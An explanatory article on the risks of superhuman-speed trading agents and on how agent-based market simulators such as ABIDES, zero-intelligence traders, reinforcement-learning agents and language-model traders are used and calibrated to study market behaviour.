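# Risks of superhuman-speed trading agents and how simulated markets are used to study them

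## Machine traders, order books and the speeds at which they act

A trading agent is a computer program that decides when to buy and sell a financial asset and sends its orders to an exchange without a person approving each one. Such programs now place most of the orders in large financial markets. Many of them act at superhuman speed, completing an action before a person could notice the situation and respond. The best-known form is high-frequency trading, in which firms hold what they buy only briefly and depend on very low latency, meaning a very short delay between an event in the market and the arrival of their response at the exchange.

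Such trading is a worry because a market can go wrong faster than anyone can step in, as the American stock market did in the flash crash of May 2010. Researchers and central banks cannot crash a real market as an experiment, so they also study the problem on simulated exchanges, where programmed traders deal with one another. Most real and simulated exchanges use a limit order book.

### The limit order book

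A limit order book is an exchange's list of waiting buy and sell offers, ranked by price and then by time of arrival. A trader adds to the list by sending a limit order with a quantity and the worst price they will accept. The order waits until somebody trades against it or the trader cancels it. A market order has a quantity but no price limit, and the exchange fills it at once from the best offers on the other side.

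Suppose sellers are offering 200 shares at $100.01, 300 at $100.02 and 500 at $100.05, while the highest bidder wants 400 at $100.00. A market order to buy 600 shares arrives. The exchange starts with the cheapest offer and works upward, so the buyer gets 200 shares at $100.01, 300 at $100.02 and the last 100 at $100.05.

| Side | Price (dollars) | Shares before | Shares after |
|---|---|---|---|
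| Sell | 100.05 | 500 | 400 |
| Sell | 100.02 | 300 | 0 |
| Sell | 100.01 | 200 | 0 |
| Buy | 100.00 | 400 | 400 |

The buyer pays 20,002 + 30,006 + 10,005 = 60,013 dollars, an average of 100.0217 a share. That is 7 dollars more than 600 shares would have cost at 100.01, the price quoted when the buyer sent the order. The order affects the next buyer more, because the best offer is now 100.05.

The *spread* is the gap between the best buying and selling prices. In the example above, the trade widened it from 0.01 to 0.05. *Depth* is the quantity on offer at or near those prices. Before the trade, 500 shares were on offer within two cents of the best bid, and afterwards there were none. *Liquidity* is how much people can trade quickly without moving the price far. The book was liquid enough for an order of 150 shares, which would have left the best offer unchanged, but not for an order of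 600.

Much of the depth in a modern book comes from *market makers*, traders who offer both to buy and to sell. A market maker who bids 100.00 and offers 100.01 earns a cent whenever both sides trade, but bears the risk that the price may fall after it buys stock and before it sells. Market makers can usually cancel their orders at any moment, so the depth they provide can disappear suddenly.

*Price discovery* is the process by which trading brings a price into line with what traders know about an asset's value. If the buyer of the 600 shares had good reason to expect strong earnings, the move to 100.05 reflected some of that knowledge. If the buyer was a pension fund investing its monthly contributions, the move reflected no new knowledge about the shares' value, and sellers would probably soon refill the gap. Other traders see the same change in the book in both cases, so they have to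 guess the reason for the purchase, and those with the fastest machines have to guess first.

### How fast each participant acts

Trading firms rent space for their servers inside the exchange's own data centre, and the fastest put their trading logic on field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose circuits can be configured for a single task. *Exstill* (2026), a chip-design paper, puts the record for such hardware at 13.9 nanoseconds, measured from when the card has received all the market data it needs to when its order starts to leave. Light travels about four metres in that time. The figure comes from a benchmark of one card and excludes the time the order takes to reach the exchange.

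Firms in a live market compete on a slower timescale, but still far too fast for people to perceive. In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2020) examined exchange messages for the large British companies in the FTSE 100 index, including the failed attempts to trade or cancel that ordinary order-book data omit. When several firms raced for the same opportunity, the race most often lasted 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). An exchange that ranks orders by arrival time therefore has to distinguish messages that arrive microseconds apart.

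People are several orders of magnitude slower than machine traders. In laboratory tests, a person needs about a quarter of a second to press a button when a light comes on, a task that involves no judgement. Working out whether a price has dropped because of real news, a faulty program or a market maker's withdrawal takes minutes, and longer if several firms have to compare what they saw.

Language models act more slowly than a reflex but faster than a diagnosis. *Win Fast or Lose Slow* (2025) introduced a simulated high-frequency trading benchmark for them, and *Exstill* reports that a 14-billion-parameter model took 0.71 to 1.30 seconds per decision on that benchmark.

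| Event | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest recorded hardware response | 13.9 nanoseconds | *Exstill* |
| Most common race between fast traders | 5–10 microseconds | Aquilina and colleagues |
| Person's reaction to a simple signal | about 0.25 seconds | Laboratory rule of thumb |
| Trading decision by a 14-billion-parameter language model | 0.71–1.30 seconds | *Exstill* |
| Person's diagnosis of a market fault | minutes | Rough estimate |

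The language model's fastest decision takes 0.7 seconds, as long as 70,000 consecutive races of 10 microseconds each. The model's row is the most likely to become outdated, because faster chips shorten the decision time, while models that reason at length before they answer lengthen it to several seconds or more.

### Rule-based, learning and language-model traders

A rule-based trader follows instructions that a programmer has written. Foucault, Gambacorta and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Finance*, give a typical instruction, which is to buy every share available at the best offer if the stock is forecast to rise in the next five minutes. Traders have used such programs for at least twenty years, since trading platforms began to let outside software connect to them directly. Some programs make markets, and others carry out arbitrage, which means buying a security where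 it is briefly cheap and selling it, or something equivalent, where it is more expensive. Directional programs trade on information that prices do not yet reflect, and execution programs break a large order into small pieces to avoid the kind of cost that the 600-share buyer paid.

The fastest traders are rule-based because the simplest of these rules fit onto a specialised chip. These traders cannot take context into account, so they respond to an erroneous price as they would to a genuine one unless the programmer has added a check.

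Many rule-based trading programs use forecasts from machine learning models, which are statistical models fitted to past data. This complicates counting "AI traders", because the forecast comes from a learned model but a person decided what the program should do with it.

With a reinforcement-learning agent, nobody writes the trading rule. The program tries actions, receives a reward such as profit, and comes to prefer whatever has paid best. In Q-learning, the simplest common method, it keeps a table with an estimated value Q(s, a) for each action *a* in each state of the market *s*. After every action it corrects the entry:

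Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here *r* is the reward just received, and the "max" term is the value of the best action *a′* available in the next state, *s′*. The learning rate α sets how far one result shifts the estimate, and γ sets how much future rewards count. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0, an action's estimated value drops from 4 to 3.6 if the action earns nothing. Early in training the program tries many different actions; later it mostly picks the one with the highest value. The designers choose the reward and the information the program receives, and the strategy follows from those choices in ways they may not foresee.

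A reinforcement-learning trader needs a great many trials to learn, often in a simulator. Once trained, it can follow a strategy that no person wrote and act far faster than any person, because looking up a table or running a small neural network takes little computation.

A language-model agent works from text. Software gathers prices, news and current holdings into a prompt, a large language model returns a decision, and more software turns the decision into an order. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a European Central Bank research bulletin by Kartik Anand and three co-authors, contrasts reinforcement learners, which decide from past pay-offs, with language models, which reason from the context in the prompt and patterns learned in training. A language model can thus interpret a court ruling or a merger rumour that no designer anticipated.

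This breadth makes agents slower. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that reflective, multi-step reasoning yields better decisions but is too slow for high-frequency trading. As partial remedies, it describes using a fast component for routine decisions and a slower model for difficult ones, or compressing a large model into a smaller one that keeps much of its accuracy. The benchmark result above suggests that competition would push firms toward speed. According to *Exstill*, the 14-billion-parameter model traded better as its latency fell, even though the quality of its answers dropped somewhat. The simulation was built to reward speed, and the paper quoting the result promotes a faster chip, which are both reasons for caution, but the trade-off itself is hard to dispute.

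The fastest agents are not the most capable ones, and "superhuman speed" means something different for each kind. A chip that responds in nanoseconds acts before a trader's eye has registered anything. A language model that takes a second is slower than a human reflex, but it can read a company announcement and place an order before an analyst has finished the first paragraph. A supervisor might just manage to stop one such order, but could not check the reasoning behind hundreds of them as they arrive, even with faster reflexes.

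### What trading firms use in 2026

Fast automated trading is well established. According to an early-2010s introduction to the Government Office for Science's *The Future of Computer Trading in Financial Markets*, high-frequency programs accounted for over a third of British share trading by volume and close to three-quarters of American.

It is much less clear how much of today's trading involves artificial intelligence, and one prominent figure needs correcting. The ECB bulletin puts algorithmic trading "based on machine learning" at 60–70% of share trading in the United States and other major markets, citing Foucault and colleagues. The figure probably comes from a chart in their report of the market share of all algorithmic trading, which uses Goldman Sachs data ending in 2016. If so, 60–70% is roughly the share of trading that used algorithms of any kind a decade ago and does not measure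 the use of machine learning.

Foucault and colleagues cite a 2023 survey by the Dutch markets regulator in which proprietary trading firms (those that trade with their own money) reported that 80 to 100% of their algorithms rely on machine learning. It remains unclear how many of these algorithms learn their own strategies and how many only feed forecasts into fixed rules. Some banks use reinforcement learning to carry out large orders, as the Royal Bank of Canada does with its Aiden system.

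The fullest account of current practice is *AI in Trading* (2026), a review by the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), an industry-led body in London. It finds that firms most often use AI in small modules that supply inputs, such as price forecasts or measures of liquidity, to a larger trading system. Some also use it in the system's own logic, for instance to choose which exchange to send an order to. None of these systems is fully autonomous, and the review reports no known use of generative AI, which includes language models, in direct trading. In one of its hypothetical cases, a currency dealer uses language models to turn news into signals but keeps them several steps away from the market because of their latency. In another, two market makers use reinforcement-learning agents to set bond prices with little human input. The review gives no counts, and its findings come from discussions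 with FMSB members, who have reason to present their controls as adequate.

The Bank of England relies on this review. In *Agents of change*, a speech given in June, Breeden (2026) said that trading firms for now mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but warned that this could change quickly. The review broadly supports her, since it places research reports among the support tools that do not interact with the market. However, the most common use of AI in trading in the review is the forecasting module, which is much closer to the order book than a research report is.

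Other evidence from 2026 also suggests that language models do mostly office work. *Exstill* cites the American brokerage regulator FINRA, which found that summarising documents and extracting information are the most common uses of generative AI among the firms it oversees. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that process automation was the most common application across finance as a whole. Barnes (2026), in *FILS US 2026*, a trade-press preview of a conference in Boston, reported that live use in core investment and trading work remains limited, though he added that firms may be discussing only their more conservative projects on panels. According to the ECB bulletin, private investors increasingly turn to language models for advice. The models can already move prices this way, which surveys of trading firms do not capture.

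This uneven adoption limits what researchers can learn from market records. Studies generally find that algorithmic trading has lowered the total cost of trading and improved price discovery. But as Foucault and colleagues point out, that evidence largely predates the use of AI tools in trading algorithms, and little is yet known about how machine-learning traders affect liquidity, price discovery or stability.

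## How a simulated market works and how prices form in it

In a simulated market, the price results from the orders that artificial traders send, as on a real exchange, and is not written into the program. Researchers can therefore change one detail, such as the speed of a single trader, rerun the same trading day and see what difference it makes. Economists call this method agent-based simulation because the market's behaviour arises from the separate decisions of many programmed traders, or agents.

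Researchers can run a simulated trading day with and without a particular order and compare the results, which is impossible in a real market. As Byrd, Hybinette and Balch (2019) point out in *ABIDES*, nobody can observe the same real day both with and without a purchase of a million IBM shares at 10 a.m. Their simulator, ABIDES (Agent-Based Interactive Discrete Event Simulation), is open source, and many later studies build on it.

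### Events, messages and delays

The market simulator ABIDES keeps a queue of events, each due at a specific nanosecond, and its clock jumps from one event to the next. Some other simulators instead advance time in equal steps and let every trader act at each step. An event in ABIDES is either a message from one agent to another or a wake-up call that an agent has set for itself. All messages pass through a central program, the kernel, so a trader can learn the state of the order book only through messages from the exchange, which take time to arrive.

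Two delays determine how long a trader's response takes. The kernel holds a table of latencies for every pair of agents, which can represent a server next to the exchange or one on another continent, and adds some random variation. It also holds a computing delay for each agent, the time that agent needs to reach a decision. In simplified form, the kernel repeats this cycle:

```
repeat until the queue is empty or the session ends:
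    take the event with the earliest due time
    clock = that due time
    if the receiving agent is still computing:
        return the event to the queue, due when the agent is free
    otherwise:
        the agent reacts and may send messages
        the agent is busy until clock + its computing delay
        each message falls due at clock + computing delay + latency
```

Suppose the exchange announces a new price to two traders. One has a latency of 10 microseconds and needs 5 to compute, so its order reaches the exchange after 10 + 5 + 10 = 25 microseconds. The other needs only 2 microseconds to compute but has a latency of 500, so its order arrives after 1,002 microseconds, when the best offers have probably gone. The same settings can represent a slow but capable trader, such as a language model that takes a second to decide. Its computing delay would be a billion nanoseconds, and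 the kernel would hold back all its incoming messages until it had finished.

In ABIDES, the exchange is an agent like any other. It keeps a limit order book for each stock and uses message types modeled on Nasdaq's. Because its replies take time to travel, a trader may act on a book that has already changed and pay more than it expected. Simulators without realistic delays need a separate formula for such losses, but in ABIDES they result from the simulated delays.

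ABIDES gives each agent its own stream of random numbers so that two runs can be compared. If a researcher adds one trader, the others still draw the same numbers as before, so they behave differently only because the market has changed. Byrd and colleagues used this to measure the effect of one large purchase. They simulated a trading day with 100 background traders, then repeated it with an extra agent that bought a set fraction of the shares on offer at 10:00. The price rose at once and stayed higher for some time. The buyer's average profit was $2,633 for a small purchase and $12,502 for the largest, although the profit per share fell from $2.14 to $1.60.

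That profit is somewhat suspect because the buyer had no information about the company. ABIDES values a trader's holdings at the latest market price, which the purchase had raised. Selling the shares would have pushed the price back down, so much of the gain probably existed only on paper.

### The fundamental value

Traders in a simulation need some reason to deal at around $5 a share and not at around $5,000. Byrd (2019), in *Explaining Agent-Based Financial Market Simulation*, therefore gives each asset a fundamental value, its true worth, which the designer sets and the agents know only imperfectly. In the simplest version this value, V, changes at every time step:

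V(t) = max{ 0, κm + (1 − κ)V(t−1) + u(t) }

Here *m* is the long-run mean and *u(t)* is a random shock that averages zero. The parameter κ, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the value is pulled back towards the mean. With m = 100 and κ = 0.1, a value of 110 becomes 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 110 = 109 before the shock. The "max" keeps the value from turning negative.

This formula needs a calculation for every step, which wastes a great deal of computing when the steps are nanoseconds and most of them are empty. ABIDES markets usually rely on a continuous version, the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, which lets the program jump straight to the next moment when an agent needs the value. If the value is now V₀, its value after a time *t* is a random draw from a normal distribution with

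mean = m + (V₀ − m)e^(−θt)

variance = σ²(1 − e^(−2θt)) / 2θ

where θ is the speed of return to the mean and σ the volatility. As *t* grows, the first expression approaches *m* and the starting value ceases to matter. Small shocks alone do not produce anything that looks like a real share price, so Byrd adds rare large jumps, up or down, to represent major news.

Traders never see V itself. When an agent wakes up, it receives V plus a random error and combines this observation with its earlier estimate, giving more weight to whichever is more reliable:

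new estimate = (a × old estimate + b × observation) / (a + b)

The weight *a* is the variance of the observation error, and *b* is the variance of the error in the old estimate. If the old estimate is 100 with a variance of 4, and the observation is 105 with a variance of 1, the new estimate is (1 × 100 + 4 × 105) / 5 = 104. Each agent draws its own errors, so agents disagree about the value and have a reason to trade.

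### The standard population of traders

Most ABIDES markets contain four kinds of background trader, and *DSLOB* (Cao, El-Laham and colleagues, 2022) describes their rules. Several of the rules use the mid-price, halfway between the best bid and the best offer.

| Agent | When it acts | Decision rule |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | At random times | Buy or sell at random |
| Value | At random times | Buy if the mid-price is below the agent's estimate of fundamental value, sell if it is above |
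| Momentum | At fixed intervals | Buy if the short-run average price is above the long-run average, sell if it is below |
| Market maker | At fixed intervals | Place buy orders below the mid-price and sell orders above it, at several price levels |

Noise agents represent private investors who trade for their own reasons (*Limited or Biased*, 2022). Momentum agents do not estimate what the share is worth. In *Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), they compare the average price over the last 20 steps with the average over the last 50, and buy if the 20-step average is higher, for example 100.40 against 100.10.

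The mix of trading agents varies from study to study. *Optimal Execution with Reinforcement Learning in a Multi-Agent Market Simulator* (Hafsi and Vittori, 2024) uses the ABIDES reference population of 1,000 noise agents, 102 value agents and 12 momentum agents, plus market makers. *Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning* uses 100 noise agents, 10 value agents and 10 momentum agents. Momentum agents make up about 1% of these three groups in the first market and 8% in the second. Since they buy into rising prices and sell into falling ones, that difference could matter a good deal for stability, and researchers can settle on the right mix only by fitting it to real data.

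The traders in these populations are also slow. Hafsi and Vittori had their market makers update prices once a second, which they describe as more realistic than the usual settings, and the market maker in *Limited or Biased* acts once a minute. Real firms compete to be microseconds faster than one another. A simulator with a nanosecond clock can simulate high-frequency trading, but only if the researcher adds fast traders to the market.

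### How the price approaches the value

Suppose good news raises the fundamental value from 100 to 103 while the price is still 100. Value agents wake up one by one, and most of their new estimates are above 100, so they buy and use up the cheapest sell orders. The market makers then place their next orders around a higher mid-price. Once the short-run average price rises above the long-run average, momentum agents buy too, which speeds up the rise and may carry the price past 103. Value agents who think the share is overpriced then sell. The resulting price reflects many separate estimates and can be more accurate than most of them because their errors partly cancel.

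Researchers can deliberately change conditions in a simulated market to test how other programs respond. Cao and colleagues shifted the value that the value agents observe and made those agents trade more often for a while, as investors do after important news. They then tested price-forecasting programs trained on calm periods. The typical error of DeepLOB, a neural network for order-book data, rose from 0.66 in a calm market to 2.25 after a large shock. The error of AdaRNN, which was designed to cope with changing conditions, stayed at about 1.0 throughout. This comparison would be hard to make with real data, because nobody labels when conditions change.

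This convergence is partly built into the simulation, however, because trading does not affect the fundamental value, and value agents keep receiving roughly correct reports of it no matter how far the price has moved. During a real crash, investors may doubt that the old value still holds, and the crash can do lasting damage to the companies whose shares are falling. A quick recovery in a simulated market of this kind is therefore weak evidence that a real market would recover.

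To measure price discovery, researchers calculate how far trades typically take place from the fundamental value. For *n* trades at prices pᵢ, when the fundamental value was Vᵢ, a common form is

distance = √[ (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − Vᵢ)² ]

In some laboratory markets, the traded good has no fundamental value. Each buyer has a private value for the good and each seller a private cost, and trade prices are compared with the equilibrium price, at which buyers want as many units as sellers offer. Smith's alpha, named after the economist Vernon Smith, is the typical distance of trade prices from the equilibrium price, as a percentage of the equilibrium price.

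The other common measure, allocative efficiency, is the share of the possible gains from trade that the traders achieve. Suppose three buyers value a good at $10, $8 and $5, and three sellers can supply it for $3, $6 and $9. The largest possible gain is (10 − 3) + (8 − 6) = $9, from two trades. But if the $10 buyer trades with the $9 seller and the $8 buyer trades with the $3 seller, the gain is only 1 + 5 = $6. The remaining buyer and seller cannot trade profitably, so efficiency is 6/9, or 67%. Prices do not enter the calculation because a higher price only moves part of the gain from buyer to seller, so a market can be highly efficient even when prices are far from equilibrium.

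### Gode and Sunder's random traders

When the stock market crashed in October 1987, many reports blamed program trading. Sunder (2022), in *The Importance of Structural Rationality*, recalls that he doubted this explanation and set up a course on trading programs at Carnegie Mellon University. Six buyers and six sellers, mostly business students, first traded by keyboard in a laboratory market. Prices soon settled near the $82 to $86 range that theory predicts. The students then wrote programs to trade in their place, and prices reached the same range but were more volatile.

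The students also asked Sunder for a program to compete against. He and Dan Gode wrote one that was a single line of code. Each seller asked a random price between its cost and $200, and each buyer bid a random price between zero and its value. The programs had no memory and did not learn, and their only restriction was that they could not propose a trade at a loss. With twelve copies in the market, prices varied more than before but still ended up close to the predicted level, and efficiency was about 99%, as with the students. Gode and Sunder assumed their software was faulty and spent months looking for the error. They found many bugs, but fixing them did not change the result.

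Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, named these programs and compared them with human traders and with random traders free to make losses. *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* (2009) reproduces the average efficiency for five markets, each with its own supply and demand:

| Market | Random traders, losses allowed | Random traders, no losses | Human traders |
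|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| 2 | 90.0% | 99.2% | 99.1% |
| 3 | 76.7% | 99.0% | 100.0% |
| 4 | 48.8% | 98.2% | 99.1% |
| 5 | 86.0% | 97.1% | 90.2% |

The random traders who could not make losses did slightly better than people in two markets and clearly better in a third. The ban on losses rules out harmful trades, and the auction accounts for most of the rest of their performance. A buyer who values the good at $150 draws bids from a wider range than one who values it at $60, so it tends to bid higher and trade earlier. Low-cost sellers also tend to trade early. As these traders leave, the range of prices at which the remaining traders can deal narrows towards the equilibrium price.

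Gode and Sunder concluded that efficiency comes largely from the rules of the market rather than the traders' intelligence. They count the ban on losses as one of those rules, which is questionable because an exchange can check whether a buyer is able to pay but not what the good is worth to the buyer. In a real market, avoiding bad deals is therefore mostly up to the traders.

Later work narrowed the claim about prices. Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten showed that the random traders' average price comes close to equilibrium only when the supply and demand curves are about equally steep. According to *Adaptive-Aggressive Traders Don't Dominate* (2019), their prices do not converge on the equilibrium at all when one of the curves is flat. Prices did converge in such markets with Cliff's traders, which adjust their profit margins by a simple learning rule. *Parameterised-Response Zero-Intelligence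 Traders* (2021) adds that, as Gode and Sunder noted, the way random traders divided the gains matched theory less closely than the way people did. Traders therefore need some intelligence for prices to be reliable, even though the market can be efficient without it.

The experiment also differs from a stock market. Its buyers wanted the good for its own sake, whereas investors often buy shares to resell them, so the price they will pay depends on what they expect others to pay. The high efficiency of random traders does not mean that a stock market full of simple, fast programs would be stable. A sensible price in a simulation also does not prove that the simulated traders behave like real ones, since random programs can produce a sensible price too.

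Random traders are still common in simulations, usually in a more complex form. Byrd describes one version in which the agent starts from its estimate of the fundamental value and adds or subtracts a little depending on how many shares it already holds. It then draws a random profit and sets its price to earn that amount. If it values the next share at $99.80 and draws a profit of 25 cents, it bids $99.55.

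### Adding a reinforcement-learning agent

Recorded market data are poorly suited to training a reinforcement-learning agent, because recorded prices do not react to its orders. Simulated prices do, but ABIDES originally ran each simulation without pausing, so a learning program had to run inside the simulator. In *ABIDES-Gym*, Amrouni, Moulin and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the kernel so that a placeholder agent can pause the simulation at set times. The learning program then receives a description of the market and chooses an action, which becomes the first event when the simulation resumes.

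In one example, an investor agent trades one stock for a day and acts once a minute. Each time, it receives its holdings, the spread, the balance between buy and sell orders near the top of the book, the gap between the mid-price and the last trade, and the three latest price changes. It can then buy 100 shares, sell 100 shares or do nothing. Its reward is the change in its wealth since the previous minute. The agent learned by deep Q-learning, which uses a neural network in place of ordinary Q-learning's table of estimated values. It found a profitable strategy in all three training runs, which started from different random numbers.

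Such an agent learns from the simulator's faults as readily as from its realistic features. In a second example, the agent had to carry out a large order cheaply. Amrouni and colleagues saw occasional jumps in the reward and traced them to rare, unrealistic behaviour of the artificial market. A strategy that relies on this behaviour would be worthless on a real exchange.

The reward also needs careful design. Hafsi and Vittori trained an agent to buy a fixed number of shares within 30 minutes, with a decision every second. For each purchase of Q shares at price P, the reward is

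Q(P₀ − P) − αd

where P₀ is the price at the start, *d* is the amount of depth the order consumes, and α sets the penalty for consuming it. Without this penalty the agent would learn slowly, because most price changes have nothing to do with its own orders and hide the effect of its trades. A further penalty applies to any shares it has failed to buy when time runs out. The agent outperformed standard methods, including one that splits the order into equal pieces at equal intervals. According to Hafsi and Vittori, an earlier agent in the same simulator had merely learned to copy that equal-pieces method, so the outcome depends on how researchers set up the task as well as on the market.

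In both studies, a single agent learns while all the others follow fixed rules. This is enough to train a trader, but it cannot show how learning traders adapt to one another. *ABIDES-MARL* (2025) extends the simulator so that several agents can learn at once.

### Adding a language-model agent

In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira (2025) built a market for agents that read and write text. Language models are too slow to trade continuously, so they trade in rounds. In each round, every agent submits its orders, the program puts the agents in a random sequence, and an order book matches buyers with sellers. The agents cannot borrow money or sell shares they do not own.

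Each agent receives a system prompt and a user prompt. The system prompt sets the agent's character and stays the same throughout. One system prompt reads in full: "You are a speculator who tries to profit from market inefficiencies." The user prompt changes every round and contains the order book, recent prices, the agent's cash and shares, and facts about dividends and interest. The agent must answer in a fixed format with an estimate of the share's value, a forecast of the next price, its orders and its reasons. Software checks that the agent has enough cash or shares for its orders, then passes the orders to the exchange.

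The share pays a dividend of either $2.40 or $0.40 each round with equal probability, an average of $1.40, and cash earns 5% interest. If the market never ends, the share's fundamental value is the average dividend divided by the interest rate, 1.40 / 0.05 = $28. In one example, the last price was $29.00. The speculator correctly calculated the $28 value, predicted that the price would stay at $29.00, and offered 1,000 shares at $29.50.

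All the agents ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. To see how they decide, Lopez-Lira varied the price from 0.1 to 3.5 times the fundamental value and kept everything else the same. Agents prompted as value investors tended to buy below the fundamental value and sell above it, while those prompted as momentum traders responded more to recent trends. The agents followed their instructions even when this lost them money. In this respect they resemble rule-based traders, with a prompt in place of the program, and much of what such a market does depends on who writes the prompts. If many agents share an underlying model, they may also react alike.

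Lopez-Lira ran two 15-round simulations to test whether trading among eight such agents would bring the price to the fundamental value of $28. The price rose towards $28 when trading began at $14, but stayed well above $28 to the end when trading began at $56. Lopez-Lira concludes that under these conditions the agents correct underpricing better than overpricing.

The choice of agents is another possible explanation. Two of the eight were prompted to expect the higher dividend with a probability of 80 to 90%, and none were prompted to expect the opposite. At those odds the average dividend is $2.00 to $2.20, which makes the share worth $40 to $44. These two agents could have kept the price above $28, but not at $56. Lopez-Lira also gives no statistics over repeated runs. The printed example for the speculator lists a starting price of $56 and a price of $28 one round later, so if it comes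 from a real run, a high price can fall to $28 within one round. The result is weak evidence about language models in general until someone repeats the experiment many times with a balanced group of agents and newer models.

Every agent in this market acts once per round, however long it takes to think, so the market cannot show what happens when language models compete with faster programs. An event queue like the one in ABIDES could show this if each model's computing delay matched its real response time.

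### Results that come from the program

Lopez-Lira shuffles the order of the agents in every round so that none has a lasting advantage. A fixed order can create patterns that look like economic effects. Steinbacher, Steinbacher and Steinbacher (2025) demonstrated this in *The Impact of Sequential versus Parallel Clearing Mechanisms in Agent-Based Simulations*, using five identical companies, A to E. Each of 10,000 random traders started with $200 and ten shares in each company, priced at $10 a share. In each of 5,000 periods, the traders placed orders for all five shares, and the program then cleared the order books by matching the orders and carrying out the trades.

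When the program cleared the books one after another, always starting with A, share A ended up the most expensive, followed by B, C, D and E. When it cleared all five books in parallel, the prices stayed close together. The average final price was similar under sequential and parallel clearing (16.61 and 16.94), but the standard deviation across the five shares was 3.188 with sequential clearing and 0.241 with parallel clearing.

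If a simulated market offers companies' shares to each trader in a fixed order, the companies at the front get more buyers and their prices rise, because traders run out of cash. Suppose a trader has $10, each share costs $10, and the trader wants to buy each one with a probability of 1/2. The chance of buying A is 1/2. The trader can buy B only if the $10 is still there, so the chance falls to 1/4 for B and 1/8 for C. Someone who saw only the prices might conclude that investors preferred company A, when the companies differed only in their place in the order.

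Steinbacher and colleagues conclude that simulations of this kind need parallel computing, but their own program suggests that a simpler method might be enough. Their mathematical argument assumes that under parallel clearing each trader can spend the full budget on every share, whereas their code still carries out one trade at a time and checks the trader's remaining cash. The code removes the bias by mixing trades in the five shares together, so a program that picked the next share at random after every trade would probably work as well. ABIDES mostly avoids the problem because it processes events in order of arrival, although it orders events within the same nanosecond arbitrarily.

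The basic trading rules can shape the outcome even more strongly. *Bimodal Dynamics of the Artificial Limit Order Book Stock Exchange* (Steinbacher, Steinbacher and Steinbacher, 2025) simulates a similar market with a single share. For some amounts of starting cash, the price settled around a positive level in some runs and fell to zero and stayed there in others, even though the starting conditions were identical. The traders in this market have no fundamental value to guide them. Each expects the next price to be within 15% of the current one, so when the price is close to zero, all the forecasts are too, and nothing pushes the price back up. A single run could therefore show either a crash or a stable price, depending on the random numbers. To interpret a simulated crash, researchers need to know how often it happens over many runs and whether it still happens when the traders have some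 independent idea of what the share is worth.

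## Fitting a simulated market to data and using it to assess risk

A simulated market has many settings that nobody can look up, such as how many momentum traders there are, how often they act and how large their orders are. Public market data rarely show who sent an order, so researchers usually calibrate the market by trying different settings until the simulated prices resemble real ones. Validation means checking the calibrated market against facts that weren't used to choose the settings.

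### Choosing the parameters

Researchers begin by picking some statistical regularities of real markets, known as stylised facts, that the simulation should reproduce. Vyetrenko, Byrd and colleagues (2019), in *Get Real*, collected more than twenty from earlier studies. Many concern returns. If *m* is the mid-price, the return over an interval Δ is

r = ln m(t + Δ) − ln m(t)

which for small moves is almost the same as the percentage change in price.

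Real returns have fat tails, which means very large moves are much more common than under a normal distribution. The usual measure is kurtosis, the average fourth power of a return's distance from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. It equals 3 for a normal distribution and is higher for share returns. Volatility also comes in clusters. Large moves tend to follow large moves, whether up or down, so squared returns in nearby periods are correlated. The returns themselves show little correlation over periods longer than about 20 minutes, presumably because traders who spot a pattern trade on it until it disappears.

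The method of simulated moments combines such comparisons into one number. A moment here is a summary statistic, such as a variance or a correlation. For each candidate set of parameters θ, researchers run the simulation many times, average each statistic over the runs and calculate

D(θ) = [s(θ) − s*]ᵀ W [s(θ) − s*]

where s(θ) is the list of simulated statistics, s* is the list of real ones and W is a matrix of weights. They choose the θ with the smallest D. If W has entries only on its diagonal, D is the sum of the squared gaps, each multiplied by its weight. A common choice of weight is 1 divided by the square of the statistic's standard error, so that a statistic counts for more if the real data pin it down precisely.

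Suppose a researcher sets the share of momentum traders using two moments, the kurtosis of returns and the correlation of successive squared returns. In this invented example, the moments in the real data are 8 and 0.20, with standard errors of 2 and 0.05. The weights are then 1/2² = 0.25 and 1/0.05² = 400.

| Momentum traders | Kurtosis | Correlation of squared returns | Distance D |
|---|---|---|---|
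| 2% | 5 | 0.10 | 6.25 |
| 5% | 7 | 0.16 | 0.89 |
| 8% | 9 | 0.35 | 9.25 |

For the middle row, D = 0.25 × (7 − 8)² + 400 × (0.16 − 0.20)² = 0.25 + 0.64 = 0.89, so the researcher chooses 5%. Without the weights, 5% and 8% would have nearly tied, at 1.00 and 1.02, because kurtosis is a much larger number than a correlation and would have dominated D.

Real calibrations are harder because the models have many parameters and results vary randomly between runs, so each candidate set of parameter values needs many runs. *Calibrating emergent phenomena in stock markets with agent based models* (Fievet and Sornette, 2018) argued that the lack of general, reliable calibration methods was drastically limiting the use of such models. The tools have since improved. *Agent-based modeling at central banks* (Borsos, Carro and colleagues, 2025) describes open-source software from the Bank of Italy that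 searches for suitable parameter values with genetic algorithms, or with machine-learning models that approximate the simulator and run much faster.

### Testing a simulated order book

Vyetrenko and colleagues also used their list of regularities to test two populations of traders in ABIDES. One had 100 random traders, each with a rough estimate of the fundamental value. The other had 50 random traders, 24 momentum traders, a market maker and 25 traders who used recent orders to estimate which prices would be accepted. They compared these with one-minute returns of 50 randomly chosen American shares for each trading day of 2011, and with order-book data for JPMorgan shares from June 2019.

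| Property of real markets | Random traders only | Mixed population |
|---|---|---|
| Fat tails that thin out over longer intervals | Reproduced | Reproduced, closer to real data |
| No correlation between successive 30-minute returns | Not reproduced | Not reproduced, but closer |
| Correlation of squared returns that fades with time | Reproduced | Reproduced |
| Varied, skewed correlation between volume and volatility | Too little variation and skew | Too little variation and skew |
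| Busiest trading at the open and close | Not reported | Reversed |
| Realistic waiting times between orders | Not reported | Too many close to zero |

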